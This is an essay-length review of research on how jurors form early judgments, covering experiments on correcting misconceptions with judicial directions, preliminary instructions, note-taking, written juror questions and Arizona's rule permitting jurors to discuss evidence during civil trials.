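Jurors often have their own idea of what a crime is before the judge defines it. For instance, a juror may think that burglary always involves stealing. When a juror's definition is wrong, an early instruction has to compete with it, and the judge may need to correct the mistake explicitly.

In four later experiments, Smith found that people relied on their own ideas of a crime even when she withheld its name, so judges can't avoid the problem by leaving out the word "burglary". Telling people to disregard what they already believed did not work either. Their decisions became more accurate when she gave them an instruction designed to revise the mistaken idea. The experiments concerned the content of instructions more than their timing, but they suggest that just telling jurors to ignore a misconception would do little good at any point in the trial.

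Australian judges may correct misconceptions about rape during a trial. Some jurors believe that a real victim would have fought back, although many victims freeze, and a judge can direct them that a lack of resistance does not mean there was no rape. *Inoculation in the Courtroom* (2026) tested when this direction works best. Inoculation theory, a theory of persuasion, predicts that people resist a misleading argument better if they are warned about it first. A direction given before the defence cross-examines the complainant should therefore be more effective than one given afterwards.

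The experimenters randomly assigned 250 members of the Australian public to five groups. One group received the direction before the cross-examination, one during it, one after it, and one both before and after. The fifth received no direction. The timing had no significant effect on the verdicts or on how believable participants found the complainant. Participants who accepted more rape myths were less likely to convict, as were those who had served on a jury before. The experimenters suggest that jurors' existing beliefs may outweigh what the judge tells them.

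The experiment measured believability and the final verdict, not which way jurors leaned early on. It was also too small for its null result to rule out a moderate benefit from timing, though a large one is unlikely. If the groups were equal, each had 50 people. If about half of one group convicted, and a better-timed direction changed that rate by 15 percentage points, a comparison of two groups this size would miss the difference about two times in three.

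In *The effects of victim testimony order and judicial education on juror decision-making* (2022), participants learned about the events in a rape case and judged along the way whether the testimony described rape or consensual sex. Educative instructions did not affect these running judgements, but participants who received the instructions were more likely to find the defendant guilty at the end. The order of the testimony did affect the running judgements, and participants who heard about the assault early categorised the events as rape.

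Kassin and Wrightsman's early instruction seems to have changed how students interpreted the evidence, whereas the educative instructions changed verdicts without changing how participants categorised the testimony. An instruction that works like the educative ones could correct a verdict without preventing an early leaning.

Goldstein tested a warning about child witnesses on 83 male students, who judged a simulated child sexual abuse case. Some heard only standard instructions, and others also heard about children's limitations as witnesses. The instructions came either after the testimony or both before and after it. Neither the warning nor its timing affected how certain the students were of the defendant's guilt. The warning's effect on the sentence they chose did depend on timing, but that is weak evidence about whether they had kept an open mind about guilt.

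A warning may also move different jurors in opposite directions. Goldstein describes a study by Hochmuth and Wilson in which a similar caution made highly authoritarian men rate the defendant as less guilty and men low in authoritarianism rate him as more guilty. The original analysis found no significant results, and this pattern appeared only after the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the instructions, so it needs to be replicated before a court relies on it. If it holds, a warning could affect individual jurors even when its average effect is near zero.

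### Which instructions to give first

The case for instructing jurors at the start of a trial is strongest for the elements to be proved. Jurors who know these in advance seem better at matching evidence to the legal questions, and Smith's experiment suggests they may also wait longer before choosing a verdict. The case is weaker when the evidence is technical, even though jurors most need help in those trials. As a precaution, judges could describe the expected defences alongside the claims, as *The Power of 12* recommended in Arizona, so that jurors know from the start that the other side has an answer. None of these experiments isolated the effect of doing so.

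The presumption of innocence and the burden of proof also belong at the start, mainly for the legal reason that jurors are supposed to apply them from the first witness onwards. One experiment found that hearing them early changed both interim and final verdicts, but Hastie found no reliable change in verdicts when he combined them with the elements of the crimes. These experiments provide no good evidence that the beginning is the best time to warn jurors about misconceptions. A judge who wants to correct a misconception should focus first on wording the warning so that it replaces the mistaken belief with an accurate one.

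## Mock-jury experiments on note-taking and written questions

Preliminary instructions tell jurors which issues they will have to decide. Notes and written questions are meant to help them keep track of the evidence they need to decide those issues. Experimenters have tested note-taking many times, usually by measuring how much mock jurors remember after a short trial video, but they have tested written questions far less often.

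### Writing notes and rereading them

Taking notes may help a juror remember testimony, because choosing what to write makes her think about what the testimony means and how it connects with what she has already heard. Psychologists call this the encoding effect. Notes can also help later, when she rereads something she has forgotten, which is called the external storage effect. If a judge collects the notes before deliberation, as sometimes happens in England, jurors keep only the encoding benefit.

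In the garden-centre case, a juror who wrote down when the cone was put out can check the time after the judge has explained the law. That fact could change her mind about what happened, even though taking notes didn't stop her from settling on a story early.

But a juror who already believes the shop was careless may leave the cone out of her notes, or write "knew about leak, put out cone", which mixes the manager's testimony with her own interpretation. When she rereads her notes two days later, they will seem to confirm her story, and she may trust them more than her memory. One-sided notes could therefore make an early story harder to correct than if she had taken no notes.

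### How much note takers remember

Rosenhan, Eisner and Robinson (1994), in *Notetaking Can Aid Juror Recall*, showed 144 students a 75-minute video based on a complicated civil fraud case. Half could take notes, and they kept their notes during a test of mostly open-ended questions. The note takers remembered more and felt more involved in the trial. Those whose notes were longer, more accurate and better organised also remembered more accurately.

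The size of the benefit is hard to judge. Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004), in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, report that the most common score was 39 among note takers and 10 among the others. The most common score can be far from the average, though, and Rosenhan's team described the improvement as statistically significant but "not robust". Since the note takers had their notes in front of them, the experiment also can't show whether writing notes helped them take in the evidence (encoding) or the notes helped as a record to consult (storage).

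In a 1994 experiment with a civil trial, ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois tested whether mock jurors benefit from writing notes or from having them available. Some jurors took notes and kept them, some took notes and then lost access to them, and some took none. Both groups of note takers recalled more than those who took none, and the two groups did not differ, so the benefit came from writing the notes.

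In later mock trials of complex injury claims, ForsterLee and Horowitz found that juries with notes organised the evidence better and kept their deliberations more closely focused on it. They were also better at recognising facts from the case and rejecting statements that had never been in it. Testing whole juries was useful because real jurors use their notes together. But these results don't show that notes keep jurors from deciding too early, since a jury can discuss the evidence in an orderly way after most of its members have made up their minds.

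In *The Impact of Note Taking Style and Note Availability at Retrieval*, Thorley, Baxter and Lorek tested whether the kind of notebook matters. Their 130 participants, mostly students, watched a 30-minute video of a real murder retrial. The prosecution said Daniel Bias had shot his wife, while the defence said she had threatened suicide and the gun went off as he tried to take it from her. Some participants got a blank pad, and others got a notebook with a heading for each witness and separate spaces for the prosecution's and the defence's questions and answers. Hope, Eales and Mirashi had introduced this notebook design in 2014.

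Half of each note-taking group had to hand in their notes after the video. Everyone then gave a verdict and wrote down as much of the trial as they could remember. The researchers had divided the evidence and arguments into 210 details and counted how many appeared in each person's notes and recall.

| Group (26 people in each) | Details in their notes | Details recalled |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | none | 7% |
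| Blank pad, handed in | 14% | 11% |
| Blank pad, kept | 16% | 12% |
| Headed notebook, handed in | 26% | 12% |
| Headed notebook, kept | 26% | 18% |

A typical participant without notes recalled about 15 of the 210 details, while one who kept a headed notebook recalled about 38. Keeping the notes made no significant difference for participants with blank pads, as in the 1994 experiment, but it did for those with headed notebooks, perhaps because their notes contained more and were easier to search.

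Even participants who kept their notes did not use everything in them. Those with blank pads had written down 16 per cent of the details on average but reported only 12 per cent in the recall test. Notes are useful as external storage only if a juror goes back to them and can find what she wrote.

In a 2012 article, Strub and McKimmie reported that note takers who reviewed their notes were less influenced by stereotypes than those who did not. Jurors can use a stereotype to fill a gap in a story, so rereading their notes may weaken a story that rests on one, provided that the notes include testimony that doesn't fit the stereotype. This would be a more direct benefit than better recall, though it wouldn't show up in a count of details.

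The note takers in the murder experiment did no better than the others on a true-or-false test about the trial. Thorley and colleagues suggest that the statements in such a test jog people's memories, so those without notes do just as well. The way they formed the groups is also a weakness. Each group had its own day of the week, and participants chose a session without knowing which procedure it would use. People who were free on Mondays may have differed from those free on Thursdays, although it is hard to see why this would produce the pattern in the table.

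### Evidence recalled and the verdict

In the murder experiment, about 46 per cent of participants voted guilty, and neither the kind of notebook nor access to it predicted their verdicts. But with 26 people in a group, a comparison between two groups could reliably detect only a gap of at least nearly 40 percentage points. Notes might also change individual verdicts without changing the average. In a balanced case, a juror who remembers more evidence for both sides has no obvious reason to shift towards either verdict.

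Individual jurors' votes are closely related to what they remember. In *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors’ Note Taking*, Lorek, Centifanti and colleagues (2019) had 60 students watch two trial videos a week apart, one of the Bias case and one of a civil claim over a car crash. All of them took notes, handed them in, gave a verdict and then recalled the evidence. The study mainly tested whether jurors improve with practice. The students wrote down more correct details at the second trial (48 on average, against 41 at the first) but did not recall significantly more.

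The researchers had also asked other participants to pick out the evidence most likely to decide each case. This produced sixteen items for the Bias trial, eight pointing to guilt and eight to innocence. For instance, the victim was right-handed but had been shot on the left side of her head, which suggested murder. Each additional item pointing to guilt that a juror recalled multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 5.35, and each additional item pointing to innocence divided them by about 4.5.

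A juror who was equally likely to convict or acquit would have about an 84 per cent chance of convicting if she recalled one more incriminating item, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 93 per cent. In the civil trial, each extra item a juror recalled against the driver roughly doubled the odds of finding the driver liable, but recalling evidence in the driver's favour had no significant effect.

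Lorek and colleagues take these results to confirm that the most important evidence plays a role in verdicts. A juror who forgets that the victim was right-handed may indeed acquit for that reason. But the students gave their verdicts before they recalled the evidence, so those who had decided on guilt may have found it easier to remember what supported their decision. This is quite plausible, because people in Pennington and Hastie's memory test "recognised" sentences that fitted their own verdict even when nobody had said them.

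An earlier experiment by Costabile and Klein has the same problem. Mock jurors who forgot a recorded confession were less likely to convict. Forgetting it may have made them more willing to acquit, but they may also have forgotten it because they had never believed it.

The notes could help settle which comes first, because jurors write them before they give a verdict. Lorek's team scored both the notes and the jurors' recall for evidence on each side, but compared only recall with the verdicts. If jurors who later convicted had begun to omit defence evidence from their notes halfway through the video, it would suggest that they were already filtering it. Showing that note-taking made the filtering worse would require a comparison with jurors who took no notes, and everyone in this experiment took them.

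### The DNA experiment

The most realistic of these experiments took place at a courthouse in Wilmington, Delaware, in late 2003. The National Institute of Justice funded it and the National Center for State Courts administered the grant. Dann, who had by then retired as a judge and had long advocated the procedures being tested, ran it with Hans and Kaye. They recruited 480 people from the local jury pool and formed 60 juries of eight.

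Each jury watched a video of a bank-robbery trial. Mitochondrial DNA from two hairs in a discarded sweatshirt matched the defendant's. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers, and it identifies a person less precisely than nuclear DNA does. An expert from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) said the match excluded at least 99 per cent of the population. The defence's expert argued that the FBI's method left out some people who could also have been the source of the hairs.

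Dann and colleagues assigned ten juries to each of six procedures. The first group had no aids. The second could take notes. The third could take notes and ask written questions, the fourth had notes and a checklist of questions about the DNA evidence, and the fifth had notes and a notebook containing the experts' slides and a glossary. The sixth had all of these aids. Every jury that could ask questions could also take notes, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of questions alone.

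The procedure for questions was close to Arizona's. Jurors submitted written questions after each expert testified, and Dann decided which were admissible. The one large difference was that a DNA specialist supplied the answers by telephone, because the witnesses were on tape. The jury received the answers in writing, so jurors could not watch a witness struggle with a question or hear the lawyers follow it up.

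Jurors took a test on the DNA evidence after the video and again after deliberating. The test had eight basic statements, including the false statement that mitochondrial DNA comes from both parents. A longer version added two statements about probability. The results below account for differences in education, which strongly affected the scores.

| Aid | Jurors offered it who used it | Effect on understanding |
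|---|---|---|
| Notes | 88% | No significant gain over juries with no aids |
| Written questions | 22% | No significant gain |
| Checklist | 86% | Higher scores on the longer test, after deliberation only |
| Notebook | 92% | Higher scores on both tests, after deliberation only |

None of the aids significantly changed scores on the basic test before deliberation. Jurors with notebooks scored higher only after deliberating, so the slides and glossary may have helped them explain the evidence to each other more than follow it the first time. Early commitment to a story happens while jurors are still listening, and the aids produced no measurable gain in understanding at that stage.

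Even the later gains were modest. When the researchers compared each group separately with the juries that had no aids, none scored significantly higher. The notebook juries did score higher than those that had only notes, which suggests that notes alone added nothing to the scores. This fits the murder experiment, where notes helped people recall the trial without prompts but did not improve their answers to true-or-false statements.

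Jurors liked taking notes, and most said the notes helped them remember. The 80 jurors who could only take notes wrote 270 words on average, though one wrote more than a thousand and three wrote nothing. Sixty-five of them wrote down instructions the judge gave at the start, which included the definition of robbery. Notes can therefore preserve a preliminary instruction as well as testimony, but nobody checked whether these jurors used the definition to sort the evidence.

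During deliberations, jurors referred aloud to their notes 142 times, and only one of these references was wrong. This suggests the notes were accurate, but accurate notes can still be one-sided. Among jurors who could take notes, 98 per cent of those with postgraduate education did so, compared with 40 per cent of those who had not finished high school. Notes may therefore give the most help to jurors who already find the evidence easiest to follow.

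Written questions had a similar limitation. Fourteen of the twenty juries that could ask questions did so, but only 35 of the 160 jurors asked one, and those 35 had taken more science and mathematics courses than the rest. Most of the others said they had no need to ask, while some said they hadn't understood enough to frame a question. The whole jury could still benefit from one member's question. The trial and deliberation took only about three hours in total, and jurors in a trial lasting several days would have more time to think of questions.

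Ten of the 49 questions for the experts concerned the FBI's DNA database, including its size and where its samples came from. A juror might ask such questions because she is undecided, or because she already doubts the prosecution and wants support for that doubt. Dann and colleagues sorted the questions by subject and did not ask jurors which way they were leaning until the video had ended.

By then, 48 per cent of jurors favoured conviction, 34 per cent favoured acquittal and the rest were unsure. These proportions were about the same under every procedure. After deliberating, 20 juries convicted, 26 acquitted and 14 could not agree.

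### Whether better memory means a more open mind

Rosenhan's students, the participants in Thorley's and Lorek's experiments, and the Delaware jurors all answered questions about the case only after the trial had ended. ForsterLee and Horowitz's reported results concern memory, deliberation and satisfaction. None of this work shows which way jurors were leaning partway through the evidence, or whether notes or questions changed their leanings. Asking for interim ratings can influence verdicts, and leaving them out avoided that risk, but any claim about early commitment therefore rests on inference.

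The usual inference, that jurors who remember more will judge later evidence more fairly, is reasonable up to a point. A juror cannot revise her story to fit testimony she has forgotten, and over a long trial, notes could help her remember the plaintiff's first witnesses as well as the defendant's last ones. But predecisional distortion concerns how she interprets the evidence. She may remember exactly when the cone was put out and still take it as proof that the shop knew about the leak.

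The Delaware data contain one hint that notes helped the side that spoke second. Jurors rated the strength of each side's case before deliberating, and only their ratings of the defence varied much between procedures. The pattern of significant differences implies that jurors who were allowed only to take notes thought the defence's case was stronger than jurors with no aids did. This is what one would expect if taking notes kept jurors more receptive to the later evidence.

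This result is weak support, though, because the researchers had not predicted it and it is one comparison among many. Jurors with notebooks could also take notes, yet they rated the defence's case lowest. They and the jurors with no aids also found the bank teller, a prosecution witness, unusually believable, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. The ratings may not have mattered much, since the verdicts jurors favoured did not differ in the same way.

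The headed notebook should be tested separately. Its separate spaces for the two sides prompt a juror to write down the defence's answer even when she thinks it unimportant, which addresses the risk of one-sided notes. Thorley and colleagues found that it produced fuller notes, but they did not count details that helped the prosecution separately from those that helped the defence. An experiment could randomly assign jurors to a blank pad, a headed notebook or no notes, present the strongest defence evidence late in the trial, and compare the verdicts and the balance of the notes. It would not ask jurors during the trial which side was winning.

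## Randomised trials of notes, questions and instructions in real courts

Mock jurors know that their verdict won't send anyone to prison or cost anyone money, and the trial they watch usually ends within a couple of hours. The psychologists Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod tested notes, written questions and early instructions in two field experiments, randomly assigning real trials to different procedures. The Scottish Government's review found only one other study in real courts that compared jurors who could take notes with jurors who couldn't, and it covered four trials.

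### How the two experiments worked

*Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials* (Heuer and Penrod, 1988) reports the first experiment, in which 29 Wisconsin judges took part. It covered 34 civil and 33 criminal trials. Each trial was randomly assigned to allow or forbid note-taking, and separately to allow or forbid written questions from jurors to witnesses. Heuer and Penrod used the same trials to test preliminary instructions and written copies of the judge's instructions, which they covered in their 1989 paper. With each of the four procedures either present or absent, there are sixteen combinations, far too many to compare one by one in 67 trials, so the useful comparison is between all the trials that had a given procedure and all those that didn't.

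The second experiment was larger but tested only notes and questions. It covered 75 civil and 85 criminal trials before 103 judges in state and federal courts in 33 states (Heuer and Penrod, 1994, *Trial Complexity*). Each judge who agreed to take part received a packet specifying which combination of notes and questions to use in the next jury trial and suggesting how to do so (Heuer and Penrod, 1996, *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking*).

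Random assignment matters here because judges given the choice might allow questions only in complicated cases, or only when the jury seemed sensible. But unlike in a mock-jury experiment, each trial was still a different case. A two-day claim over a car crash, with questions allowed, might be compared with a murder trial without them. Randomisation evens out such differences only on average, and with a few dozen trials, large differences can remain by chance. The 550 jurors in Wisconsin help less than their number suggests, because jurors on the same jury heard the same case.

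The researchers relied on questionnaires that jurors, lawyers and judges filled in after the trial. In Wisconsin, 550 jurors, 95 lawyers and 63 judges responded, though the last figure must count questionnaires rather than people, since only 29 judges took part. In the national experiment, 94 per cent of the judges and 81 per cent of the jurors replied. Jurors evaluated the trial, the people involved and the procedures. Judges also gave the verdict they would have preferred, so that the researchers could calculate how often judge and jury agreed (judge-jury agreement).

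### How often jurors used the procedures

Of the 260 Wisconsin jurors who were allowed to take notes, 172 did. Jurors could ask questions in 33 of the Wisconsin trials and submitted 88, or 2.7 per trial. Lawyers objected to 15 of these, and the judges upheld every objection. In the national experiment, jurors submitted at least one question in 51 of the 71 trials that allowed them. One jury submitted 65 questions, but jurors asked at least two questions an hour in only three trials.

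Other researchers have also found that jurors ask a few questions in most trials and a great many in a few. Nicole Mott collected jurors' questions from 130 American trials held between 1995 and 2002. The median was seven per trial, but one jury asked 130. Jurors in criminal trials asked twice as many as those in civil trials. In the Arizona murder trial of Jodi Arias, jurors asked the defendant more than 150 questions, as Herndon and Smith (2016) note in *Jurors asking questions*, a debate between two federal judges.

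Jurors asked few questions, so the experiments measured the effect of being allowed to ask more than the effect of asking. In 20 of the 71 national trials in the questions group, jurors asked none, so the averages would understate any effect on jurors who do ask.

### What notes did

In Wisconsin, jurors who took notes did no better than the others on a multiple-choice test of memory and understanding, although supporters had expected notes to improve recall. But jurors could take the questionnaire home and post it back, and they filled it in an average of 2.1 days after the trial, without their notes. The Scottish Government also points out that the researchers didn't test memory for the evidence directly, which would have been difficult because every trial had different evidence.

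In the national experiment, jurors answered before they left the courthouse, but they only rated their own memory of the evidence. Note takers rated themselves no higher than other jurors did. Such ratings can miss a real improvement. When Hope and colleagues tested their notebook with headings on 58 mock jurors, those who used it remembered more of the trial than those given blank paper, but did not rate their recall any higher. The field results are therefore weak evidence against the memory gains found in the mock-jury experiments.

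The researchers were better able to check the supposed harms. They read the jurors' notes and found them accurate. They also found that note-taking did not distract jurors, take up too much time or favour either side. In 1988 Heuer and Penrod reported that taking notes made jurors more satisfied with the trial, but in their 1996 summary of both experiments they concluded that it did not.

Critics had also feared that note takers would dominate deliberation. The experiments did not support this, but interviews elsewhere suggest that it can happen. Researchers for the New Zealand Law Commission interviewed jurors from 48 criminal trials, and some said that jurors with few or no notes tended to contribute less. In New South Wales, a juror described a colleague who filled 17 exercise books and wanted the jury to work through every one. These accounts have no comparison group, though, and the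 jurors who write the most may have talked the most anyway.

In the national experiment, jurors took proportionally more notes on the defence's case than on the prosecution's, although the defence always came last. This finding bears more directly on early commitment, because jurors who had made up their minds and stopped listening would presumably have written less. But how a juror interprets the evidence can't be inferred from how much she writes. In the garden-centre case, a juror convinced that the shop was careless might fill a page with reasons to disbelieve the manager.

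### What questions did

*Juror Questions* (Krebel, 2012) reports that jurors who could ask questions felt better informed about the evidence. They also thought the lawyers had questioned witnesses more thoroughly and were more confident that they had enough information to reach a verdict. In the national trials, questions seemed to help most when the evidence or the law was complex. Heuer and Penrod concluded that questions improved jurors' understanding and relieved their doubts about the evidence.

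These were jurors' own impressions, and jurors can feel informed without understanding the case. Written questions produced no measurable gain in understanding in the Delaware DNA experiment. Resolving a juror's doubts can also make her less open-minded. A juror who learns exactly when the worker put out the cone has a good reason to drop a doubt, but another may hear an answer that fits her story and feel surer of it than she should. Distortion grew with confidence in Carlson and Russo's experiments, so a juror who becomes too confident halfway through the trial may judge the remaining witnesses less fairly.

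Juror questions did not bring several other expected benefits. They did not clearly help juries get to the truth, and jurors, lawyers and judges were no more satisfied with the trial or the verdict. In Wisconsin, questions gave lawyers some idea of how jurors saw the case but, according to the 1996 summary, did not alert them to particular issues that needed more work.

Lawyers had feared that jurors' questions would bring out information the lawyers had deliberately omitted, or upset their strategy. Krebel reports that neither happened. Judges and lawyers thought that jurors did not ask inappropriate questions, and jurors said they were not embarrassed or angry when a lawyer objected.

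### Whether asking a question makes a juror take a side

The main legal objection to juror questions is that asking them may commit jurors to a side too early. Donald Lay, then chief judge of the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, raised it in a 1989 opinion in *United States v. Johnson*. Jurors in that case had asked a criminal defendant about his past drug use, a subject the prosecutor could not have raised. *A Fresh Look at Jurors Questioning Witnesses*, by Waterman, Bennett and Waterman, quotes Lay's argument that a juror who openly cross-examines a witness, even with a neutral question, "joins sides prematurely". Lay thought the juror might then be less receptive to a different outcome.

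A Texas appeals court reasoned similarly in *Morrison v. State*, holding that taking part in the questioning inevitably leads a juror to draw conclusions or "settle on a given legal theory" before the parties have finished and the judge has explained the law. N. Randy Smith, a federal appeals judge who refused to allow juror questions when he was a trial judge in Idaho, agrees. In a survey by Waterman and colleagues, one federal judge reported having stopped allowing questions because jurors were becoming advocates. Another who had stopped thought jurors would concentrate on their own questions instead of listening to the evidence.

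The objection is plausible on the story model. A juror in the garden-centre case might write, "Why did nobody fix the tap after the first complaint?" The question assumes that somebody should have fixed it, and writing it down may strengthen that assumption. A juror who asks what time the worker put out the cone assumes much less, but nobody can tell from the wording whether she is undecided or hopes to catch the manager in a lie.

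David Herndon, a federal trial judge in Illinois who debated Smith, said he had never seen a juror's question that suggested a premature decision. This offers limited reassurance, because he screens the questions for form and relevance, and a juror who has already decided can still write one that passes.

Lay was responding to jurors who had put their questions to the judge aloud. When jurors write their questions down and the judge reads them out, the other jurors need not know who asked, which removes the public part of the commitment. The Eighth Circuit later urged trial judges to take questions in writing or out of the other jurors' hearing. But a juror still knows what she wrote, so the written procedure only partly answers Lay's objection.

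In their 1988 paper, Heuer and Penrod admitted that they had been unable to test whether questions affected jurors' neutrality, and Lay cited this in his opinion. By 1996 they were confident, for three reasons, that jurors who may ask questions do not become advocates. Allowing questions had no significant effect on verdicts in the national experiment. Judges and juries agreed with each other about as often when questions were allowed as when they were not. Impressions of the lawyers on both sides were also slightly more favourable in trials with questions, whereas partisan jurors would be expected to think less of the opposing lawyer.

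These results are good evidence that questions don't push juries strongly towards one side, but Lay's claim was about the individual juror who asks. If questions committed some jurors to the prosecution and others to the defence, the conviction rate might not change. Judge-jury agreement is a better test because it compares verdicts within each case. But Herndon finds that one or two jurors usually ask most of the questions, and if they commit early, the jury's verdict may not change. The judge also heard the evidence in the same order as the jurors, so if judge and jurors all settled on the plaintiff's story on the first day, they would still agree.

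The national experiment was also too small to detect a modest change in how often judges and juries agreed. It compared 71 trials that allowed questions with 89 that didn't. If judges and juries normally agree in three-quarters of trials, the researchers could reliably detect only a change of about 19 percentage points or more.

Above all, a questionnaire filled in after the verdict can't establish when a juror made up her mind. She may not remember, and she has a reason not to admit that she decided on the first day, because the judge told her to keep an open mind. Smith similarly says that the harm is not easy to detect and that the reassuring studies depend on jurors' own accounts.

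The courts that have rejected Lay's argument did so mostly on principle. In *State v. Fisher* (2003), the Ohio Supreme Court dismissed the "erroneous premise that one must be passive to be impartial", observing that a judge who decides a case without a jury may question witnesses and still be impartial. Vermont's highest court agreed a year later. This is a fair reply to the claim that asking questions is improper in itself, but it doesn't show that judges or jurors stay open-minded after asking them.

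### Court pilots and surveys

Several courts have since tried juror questions and asked participants what they thought of them. Colorado's chief justice authorised a pilot in criminal trials in September 2000, according to *Jury Reform in the State Court System*. Mary Dodge's 2002 report to the state supreme court's jury committee found that the questions had "little negative impact", according to Law Week Colorado's *Questions From the Jury Box*. The pilot led to a rule allowing written questions in criminal trials unless the judge decides otherwise.

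Tennessee tested notes, questions and preliminary instructions in ten courts in 2001 and 2002. Cohen and Cohen collected questionnaires from 669 jurors, 103 lawyers and 54 judges in 60 civil and criminal trials. Jurors in most trials asked only one or two questions, though one jury asked 37. Seventy per cent of jurors called the chance to ask questions "very useful", and 6 per cent "not useful". *Implementing jury trial innovations* describes another state pilot, which covered 77 criminal and 10 civil trials and also relied on questionnaires. The state that ran this pilot changed its rules in July 2000 after very positive results.

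How a judge presents the option to ask questions affects how much jurors use it. In a project the Seventh Circuit Bar Association reported on in 2008, jurors asked questions in 83 per cent of trials, averaging six per trial day. They were more likely to ask when the judge reminded them after each witness. Krebel reports that 23 per cent of the judges and 28 per cent of the lawyers thought the questions made trials less efficient, but no judge thought they made trials less fair. In an English study, 67 per cent of jurors had wanted to ask something during the trial, but only half of those felt able to, and some thought it wasn't their place.

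Waterman and colleagues, who favour juror questions, surveyed 166 trial judges and 203 lawyers in 2015. The judges came from the Iowa state courts and the federal courts of the Eighth Circuit, and the lawyers from Iowa. Opinions depended heavily on whether the person had been involved in a trial with juror questions:

| | Judges without experience | Judges with experience | Lawyers without experience | Lawyers with experience |
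|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour juror questions | 18% | 67% | 27% | 66% |
| Think jurors ask too many | 60% | 2% | 64% | 26% |
| Think questions change the adversarial nature of trials for the worse | 45% | 16% | 53% | 24% |

Waterman and colleagues take this to mean that experience removes the fear. But judges who allow questions mostly chose to, so they probably liked the idea before they tried it. Only about 50 of the 166 judges had any experience with jurors' questions. The national experiment is more convincing on this point because trials were randomly assigned to have questions or not. It also found that judges and lawyers from trials with questions favoured the practice more than those from trials without.

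Judges who allow juror questions can learn from experience whether the questions waste time or break the rules of evidence, but not when jurors settle on a story. None of these pilots gives better evidence on early commitment than Heuer and Penrod's experiments, and most lacked the randomly chosen comparison trials that those experiments had.

### Judges and early instructions

*The Feasibility and Utility of Pretrial Instruction in the Substantive Law* (1990) surveyed California trial judges about substantive preliminary instructions. The judges thought the most important advantage was helping jurors connect the facts with the law. Their most serious objections were that it was uncertain before the trial which instructions would be needed, and that giving them risked delay.

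In the Wisconsin experiment, Heuer and Penrod found that preliminary instructions were neither impractical nor too demanding for the judge, which partly answers the practical objections. But the judges had volunteered, and those who expected the most trouble may not have taken part.

Preliminary instructions did not improve jurors' recall or reduce their confusion, but they did help jurors follow the legal guidelines when deciding and made them more satisfied with the trial. In criminal trials, jurors given preliminary instructions did slightly better on a multiple-choice test of comprehension, though the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. The Scottish Government thinks the delay before jurors took the test probably hid part of the benefit. Giving jurors a written copy of the instructions for their deliberations did not help them remember the instructions, but it seemed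 to reduce disputes about what the judge had said.

Mock-jury studies provide better evidence on whether early instructions hasten a decision. Like Vicki Smith, Bourgeois and colleagues asked mock jurors halfway through the trial whether they had decided. In the Bourgeois study, jurors who had heard the law first were no more likely to have decided than the others.

Two judges who disagree about juror questions have both given jurors instructions early. Judge Smith, who opposes questions, used to give jurors the same substantive instructions before the trial as at the end, and let them ask him about the instructions before any witness testified. Mark Bennett, a federal trial judge in Iowa who co-wrote the survey, allows questions and gives every juror a full set of final instructions before opening statements.

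Combining juror questions with preliminary instructions would meet part of the Texas court's objection, because jurors would already know the relevant law when they wrote their questions. A juror might then ask what the staff did about the water instead of whether the shop had been sued before. The Wisconsin trials varied both procedures, but only 33 allowed questions. If half of those also had preliminary instructions, a comparison would have about 16 trials on each side, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

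## A field experiment on Arizona's discussion rule

Heuer and Penrod's experiments did not test discussion, the most disputed of the four procedures. When the Arizona Supreme Court changed the rules, it planned an evaluation of discussion, which Paula Hannaford-Agor, Valerie Hans and Thomas Munsterman carried out with the National Center for State Courts. They compared real civil juries that could discuss the evidence during the trial with others that could not.

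### What each side expected

Supporters hoped that discussion would correct mistakes early, test tentative judgments and replace secret talk, as *The Power of 12* had argued. According to Diamond and colleagues, the last point came partly from a case in which jurors who shared a car to court had formed opinions about the evidence on the way. Supporters also thought that jurors could help each other decide what to ask a witness. If one juror spoke as though the case were over, another might remind her of the judge's instruction to wait.

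Decades of case law supported the opposing view. In *Winebrenner v. United States* (1945), a federal appeals court overturned two defendants' convictions because the trial judge had let the jurors discuss the case and had refused to warn them against forming an opinion. According to *Let Jurors Talk*, the court reasoned that if jurors form an opinion from the prosecution's evidence, the defendant has to change it, which in effect shifts the burden of proof onto him. In a civil trial, the plaintiff would get the same advantage by going first. Later courts were more lenient when the judge had told jurors to keep an open mind.

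Opponents also relied on two ideas from psychology. The first is public commitment, in which people who state an opinion in front of others sometimes become less willing to change it. In the garden-centre case, a juror who says over lunch that the staff plainly didn't care may find it awkward to say the next day that the warning cone changed her mind. The second is shared bias. The psychologist Robert MacCoun warned in 1995 that jurors who talk during the trial might all adopt the same bias before they have heard everything. Deliberation works partly because jurors arrive with different views of the evidence, so it is less useful when eight people have already spent a week agreeing with each other.

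These two fears lead to different predictions about the end of the trial. Jurors who share a bias should agree easily, whereas jurors who have publicly committed to opposite positions should find it hard to agree.

Diamond and colleagues thought the fear of a plaintiff's advantage was overstated. The defence also makes an opening statement and cross-examines the plaintiff's witnesses, so jurors may spend recesses discussing weaknesses in the plaintiff's story. Jurors who aren't allowed to discuss the case also form opinions, with no one to contradict them. The question is therefore whether discussion leads to more early commitment than silence does.

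### How the researchers tested the rule

The experiment ran in four Arizona counties (Maricopa, Pima, Mohave and Yavapai) from June 1997 to January 1998. The researchers randomly assigned each civil jury trial in those courts to one of two instructions. At the start of the trial, the judge either told jurors they could discuss the evidence, as Arizona's rule allowed, or gave them the traditional warning not to.

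The researchers collected usable questionnaires from 161 trials, 85 with discussion allowed and 76 without. These were about four-fifths of Arizona's civil jury trials in the period, a much more complete sample than experiments in working courts usually get. Jurors, judges, lawyers and the parties answered questions at the end of each trial. *Juror Discussions About Evidence, 1997-1998* (Hannaford, 1999) describes the archived data, which include jurors' views on how complex the case was and how important particular witnesses were.

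Despite random assignment, the trials without discussion were slightly more complex, and in Pima County the evidence favoured the plaintiff more often in the trials with discussion. The researchers accounted for both differences in their analysis.

### The juries that stayed silent

Diamond and colleagues report that 26 of the 84 juries allowed to discuss the evidence before deliberation never did so. Short, simple trials gave jurors few chances to talk, because there were few recesses and all the jurors had to be in the jury room. Some jurors felt uncomfortable talking, and these tended to be older and less educated, with lower household incomes. Others could not believe the instruction, and one juror interviewed in a pilot test recalled thinking, "did I hear her right?"

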